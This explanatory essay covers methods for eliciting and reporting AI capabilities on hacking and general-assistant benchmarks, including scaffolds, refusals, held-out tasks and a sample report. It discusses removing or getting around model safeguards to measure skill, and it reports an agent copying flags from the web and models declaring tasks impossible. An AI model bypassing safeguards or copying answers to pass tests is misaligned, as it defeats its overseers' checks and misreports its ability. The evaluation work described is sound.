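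The paper reports a headline gain of more than 40% for under $36 of computing. That gain is measured by comparing the method's best result with a single attempt, so it combines the effects of better prompts and more attempts. This way of revising prompts works only when the user can tell that an attempt failed.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues ask evaluators to raise the number of attempts and turns until the score stops improving, and to show that it has. This is a sensible minimum, but their own result shows why it isn't enough. The Naptime experiments show this even more clearly. With Meta's prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's score on the revised memory-corruption tasks levelled off far below the score the model reached with Naptime's tools.

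A plateau is more convincing if several quite different protocols level off at about the same score, if that score is well below the maximum, and if the evaluator has read the failed runs. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues found agents repeating the same command until their turns ran out, and they suspect that long runs were also reaching the model's context limit. A different scaffold might fix these problems, but more turns won't.

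At Cyber Apocalypse, a hundred more attempts by Palisade's agents would probably have improved their results very little, because most of the challenges required connections that the software couldn't make. The AI Security Institute's checklist for evaluators includes finding and fixing such gross failures, as well as exhausting the prompting techniques that might help.

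## How should a score be reported so that it can be compared?

Evaluators usually compare models by giving them all the same prompt, tools and budget, but to find out what a capable attacker or researcher could achieve, they have to look for the best protocol for each model. These two methods can rank models differently. Suppose model A solves 50% of a set of tasks in a simple shared scaffold and model B solves 45%. With the best protocol found for each, A reaches 55% and B reaches 70%. A company that plans to use the simple scaffold should choose A, but someone assessing the danger from well-equipped attackers should worry more about B.

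The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US and the EU, recommends scoring every model's answers in the same way, whatever the purpose of the test (*Best Practice*, 2026). Whether the prompts and settings should also be the same depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. A prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do with a better one. The guidance is mainly for tests without agents, but the network thinks much of it applies to agents too.

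### A shared scaffold can favour one model

A test can favor some models over others even when every model uses the same scaffold. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. In each scaffold, each model had three attempts at 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2).

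One scaffold was ReAct. In another, planner-actor-rater, the model plays three roles: it breaks the task into parts, carries them out with tools, and reviews the progress. In a third, planner-then-executor, it writes a plan without tools, then gets a fresh prompt to carry it out. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. It excludes runs affected by a software fault in Anthropic's service.

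| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The smallest differences could be luck, because noise alone would separate the best of three scores from the worst. If p(1 − p), where p is the chance of answering a given question correctly, averages 0.1, the best and worst of three equally good scaffolds would still differ by about four points on Level 1 and three on Level 2. There is therefore little evidence that GPT-5.5 is sensitive to the scaffold, but Opus's 28-point difference is far too large to be chance.

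On the harder questions, Opus depended on its scaffold at least as much as Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend on it less. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the elicitation gap will close by itself as models improve.

Part of the 28 points may come from the tools. The ReAct agent had a web browser instead of a search tool and had no text editor. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so tool differences don't affect the comparison between them. Gemini scored 75% with planner-actor-rater and 86% with planner-then-executor.

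The scaffold also affected which model came first on Level 2:

| Scaffold | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 56% | 69% |
| Planner-actor-rater | 84% | 75% |
| Best of the three for each model | 84% | 86% |

Even this reversal depends on how unfinished runs are scored. In planner-actor-rater, 18% of Opus's Level 2 runs didn't finish, mostly because of the software fault. If those runs count as wrong answers, Opus's score falls to about 70%, and Gemini leads in all three scaffolds. Reversals may also be uncommon across a wider range of models. Starace cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which the order of the models stayed stable even though their scores changed. I suspect the scaffold matters most for ranking models of similar strength, which are also the ones people most want to rank. Starace suggests running at least one alternative scaffold, which takes little extra work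 and helps show whether a score depends heavily on the scaffold.

Comparing each model at its best has a different weakness, because evaluators may not have tried equally hard with every model. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a 2024 pilot that began with a few days of automated tests. If the results suggested a worrying increase in ability, the institute spent another week or two on methods tailored to the model. This uses limited staff sensibly, but it gives the most elicitation to models that already look strong, which can exaggerate their lead. A report should therefore state how much elicitation work each model received.

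### Separating the search from the test

The AI Security Institute's checklist for elicitation experiments includes rules that make results easier to compare. Under these rules, researchers choose a suitable baseline and type of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep information about the test tasks from leaking into development. They also report failed methods in a consistent format.

The institute says it reports failures to save colleagues from repeating the work. Readers can also use the failures to see how many prompts the institute tried, and so how much of the best prompt's lead may be luck.

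To prevent leaks, the International Network recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets, an idea it credits to the institute. Evaluators use two to five tasks for early exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score.

Holding out a share of the tasks for the final score works badly on small benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks, so the final score would come from only 8 to 12 of them. With ten tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of tasks matters more than the share. Evaluators with a small benchmark can tune on a different set of tasks, as D-CIPHER did, and keep the whole benchmark for the final test.

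METR's *Autonomy evals guide* also separates development tasks from test tasks, but it has evaluators correct some failures that appear during the final test. They choose which ones based on how easy the failure would be to fix. A failure is spurious if it has a simple fix that would work on almost any task, for example when the scaffold cuts off the instructions or the model refuses. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Some failures fall in between because fixing them involves a trade-off. For example, if a model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, telling it to check less would help on that task but could hurt on others.

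Evaluators can repair a spurious failure and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures. Suppose a model solves 18 of 40 tasks, a score of 45%, and six of its failures are spurious. If the evaluators repair and rerun those six tasks and the model solves three, its score rises to 52.5%. If they count all six as successes, it rises to 60%.

The model achieved the first two scores, but the 60% is a forecast of what it could do after more elicitation. The procedure is meant to produce such forecasts, because attackers might do work that the evaluators had no time for. But readers can't compare a forecast with another model's measured score, so a report should give the number of solved tasks before and after any corrections.

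Under the procedure, evaluators also explain in writing why each failed run failed, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. An outside reviewer can check the explanations against the logs. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could complete this level of elicitation within a month, but acknowledged that it takes a lot of labour. It hadn't carried out a full evaluation this way when it wrote the procedure, and it described its categories of failure as informed guesses.

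### When a model refuses the task

A model that declines a hacking task gets the same zero as one that tries and fails. The AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 runs by nine models from two unnamed developers. Each model attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times. One model didn't engage with the task in at least 30% of its runs. In those runs, 95% of its messages were refusals, and it usually entered them into the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times across its 710 runs.

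When a model refuses some tasks, its score is consistent with a wide range of abilities. Suppose a model gets one try at each task, solves 35% of them and refuses 30%. Without the refusals, it might have solved anywhere from 35% to 65%. Dividing the 35% by the 70% of tasks it attempted gives 50%, but this assumes it would have done equally well on the tasks it refused. Models may be more likely to refuse tasks that look like real attacks, and those could be harder or easier than the rest.

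Repeated attempts help overcome refusals only if the refusals are random. A model that solves each task in 20% of the runs in which it cooperates has a pass@10 of 89% if it never refuses. If it refuses a random 30% of its runs, pass@10 is 78%. If it always refuses the same 30% of tasks, pass@10 is 62%, and more attempts can never raise it above 70%.

The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the AI Security Institute's tasks at least once in ten attempts. But 31% of the runs by one of these models contained a usage-policy warning and 10% contained an explicit refusal, so its score may understate its skill. Some older models didn't refuse outright but eventually stopped working on a task and declared it impossible, gave the user instructions or asked for help. The institute couldn't tell from the logs which of these problems a different prompt or agent would fix.

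To measure the skill itself, evaluators may test a version of the model without its safeguards or try to get around them. The AI Security Institute lists breaking safeguards among its elicitation methods. Whether to do this depends on the purpose of the test. Evaluators should leave the safeguards on when assessing what ordinary users can do with a commercial product, because the safeguards are part of the product. They should probably remove the safeguards when assessing an openly released model or the consequences of theft of the model, since an attacker could do the same. When scores with and without safeguards are both available, the difference between them shows how much the safeguards reduce the model's success on these tasks.

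A capable hacking agent without safeguards needs stronger containment. The International Network recommends running agents in isolated environments and disabling internet access unless it is essential. The report should state what the agent could access, because access can also change the score, as it did when D-CIPHER copied flags from the web.

### What published evaluations leave out

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to extract information from 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models. The papers cover medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and other applied fields, so the results may not hold for research on hacking or mathematics.

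Only 18.4% of the papers with available full text gave the date of the evaluation. Among those that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether it was on. In more than half of the abstracts, the authors drew conclusions about AI in general, although they had tested only specific models and settings.

The typical paper also tested a model well behind the best one available. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks and puts GPT-5 at 150. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart on this index. But most papers gave no evaluation date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers in the analysis that stated a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also choose their models more carefully, so it is hard to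 tell how much of the larger gap comes from the assumption.

Undisclosed settings can have a large combined effect even if each seems minor. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example with nine settings, such as the reasoning mode, tools and scaffold. If each one reduces performance to 95% of what it could be, and the effects multiply, the model shows only 63% of its ability (0.95⁹). At 90% each, it shows 39%. This calculation is only a rough guide because real settings interact, as they did in Palisade's experiments.

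Naming a setting isn't always enough either. In the transcript study, the AI Security Institute set every reasoning model to high effort, but two models from one developer hardly used their reasoning mode. A report that gave only the setting would have been accurate but misleading. Reporting the average number of reasoning tokens would have revealed the problem.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, examined recent system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model, from some of the largest AI companies. The cards contained very little information about why the companies had chosen the benchmarks they reported, whether they had tested the model on others, and whether the test data overlapped with the training data. A company could publish accurate scores and still make its model look better than it is by leaving out the tests on which it did badly.

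Carro and colleagues propose that evaluators register their plans before running a test, as researchers do for clinical trials, so that readers can see how the test differed from the plan. Starace's registered plan, for example, had reasoning switched on and the same tools in every scaffold. His paper reports that he departed from the plan on both points, so readers know that the models might have scored higher with reasoning.

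Registration is harder for elicitation, because evaluators can't name the best prompt before they have found it. They can still register the tasks reserved for the final score, the kinds of protocol they will try, how much work they will do and the stopping rule. That leaves them free to explore during tuning but prevents them from changing the final test after seeing its results.

### A minimal report of one score

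The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists the minimum that evaluators should disclose: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. Disclosing conflicts matters for a benchmark like FrontierMath, which OpenAI funded.

Some details should stay private. Publishing a successful jailbreak would help attackers, and if all the test tasks were published, they could end up in the training data of later models. The AAIMES Network suggests sharing sensitive methods only with trusted parties, such as the developer or a government institute, and giving the public a general description.

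The following report of a hacking score is invented, but it contains what a reader would need to interpret the result.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate what a skilled attacker could do with this model |
| Model | Model X, version of 14 August 2026, through the developer's own service |
| Settings | High reasoning effort, average of 900,000 reasoning tokens per run, safeguards off |
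| Tasks | 80 unpublished CTF tasks, none used for tuning |
| Prompt and scaffold | ReAct, with the best of 12 prompts on 60 other tasks. Full text and all 12 tuning scores published |
| Tools and access | Command line, Python and debugger. No internet access |
| Budget | 10 million tokens per run, counting text read and written |
| Attempts | Five independent runs per task |
| Feedback | The model learns whether each submitted flag is correct and may submit up to three |
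| Scoring | Correct flag, with an attack visible in the log. Nine crashed runs repeated. Refusals count as failures, but none occurred |
| Result | 46% of single runs succeeded. 61% of tasks were solved at least once |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals of 37–55% and 50–71% |
| Baseline | 38% of single runs, with a plain prompt and 1 million tokens |
| Check on elicitation | 48% of single runs after fine-tuning on the 60 tuning tasks |
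| Conflicts of interest | The developer provided free access but had no control over publication |

The evaluators calculate the intervals by treating the 80 tasks as a sample from a larger set of similar tasks. For the single-run score, they calculate the model's success rate on each task over its five runs. If the standard deviation of those 80 rates is 0.41, the standard error of their average is 0.41 / √80, or 4.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about plus or minus nine points. Treating all 400 runs as independent would give an interval of only about plus or minus five points, which would be too narrow because five runs on one task provide less information than single runs on five different tasks.

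Other researchers can compare two models more precisely if they know which tasks each one solved, as with the prompts in the Reveree experiment. Evaluators can publish these results under code numbers to keep the tasks secret. They can also plot the success rate against the number of tokens used, for readers with smaller budgets.

The baseline allows comparison with models that had less elicitation. Suppose another team tests Model Y on the same 80 tasks, using only the plain prompt and 1 million tokens, and reports 42%. That is four points higher than Model X's baseline, which used the same protocol, though lower than the 46% Model X reached with more elicitation.
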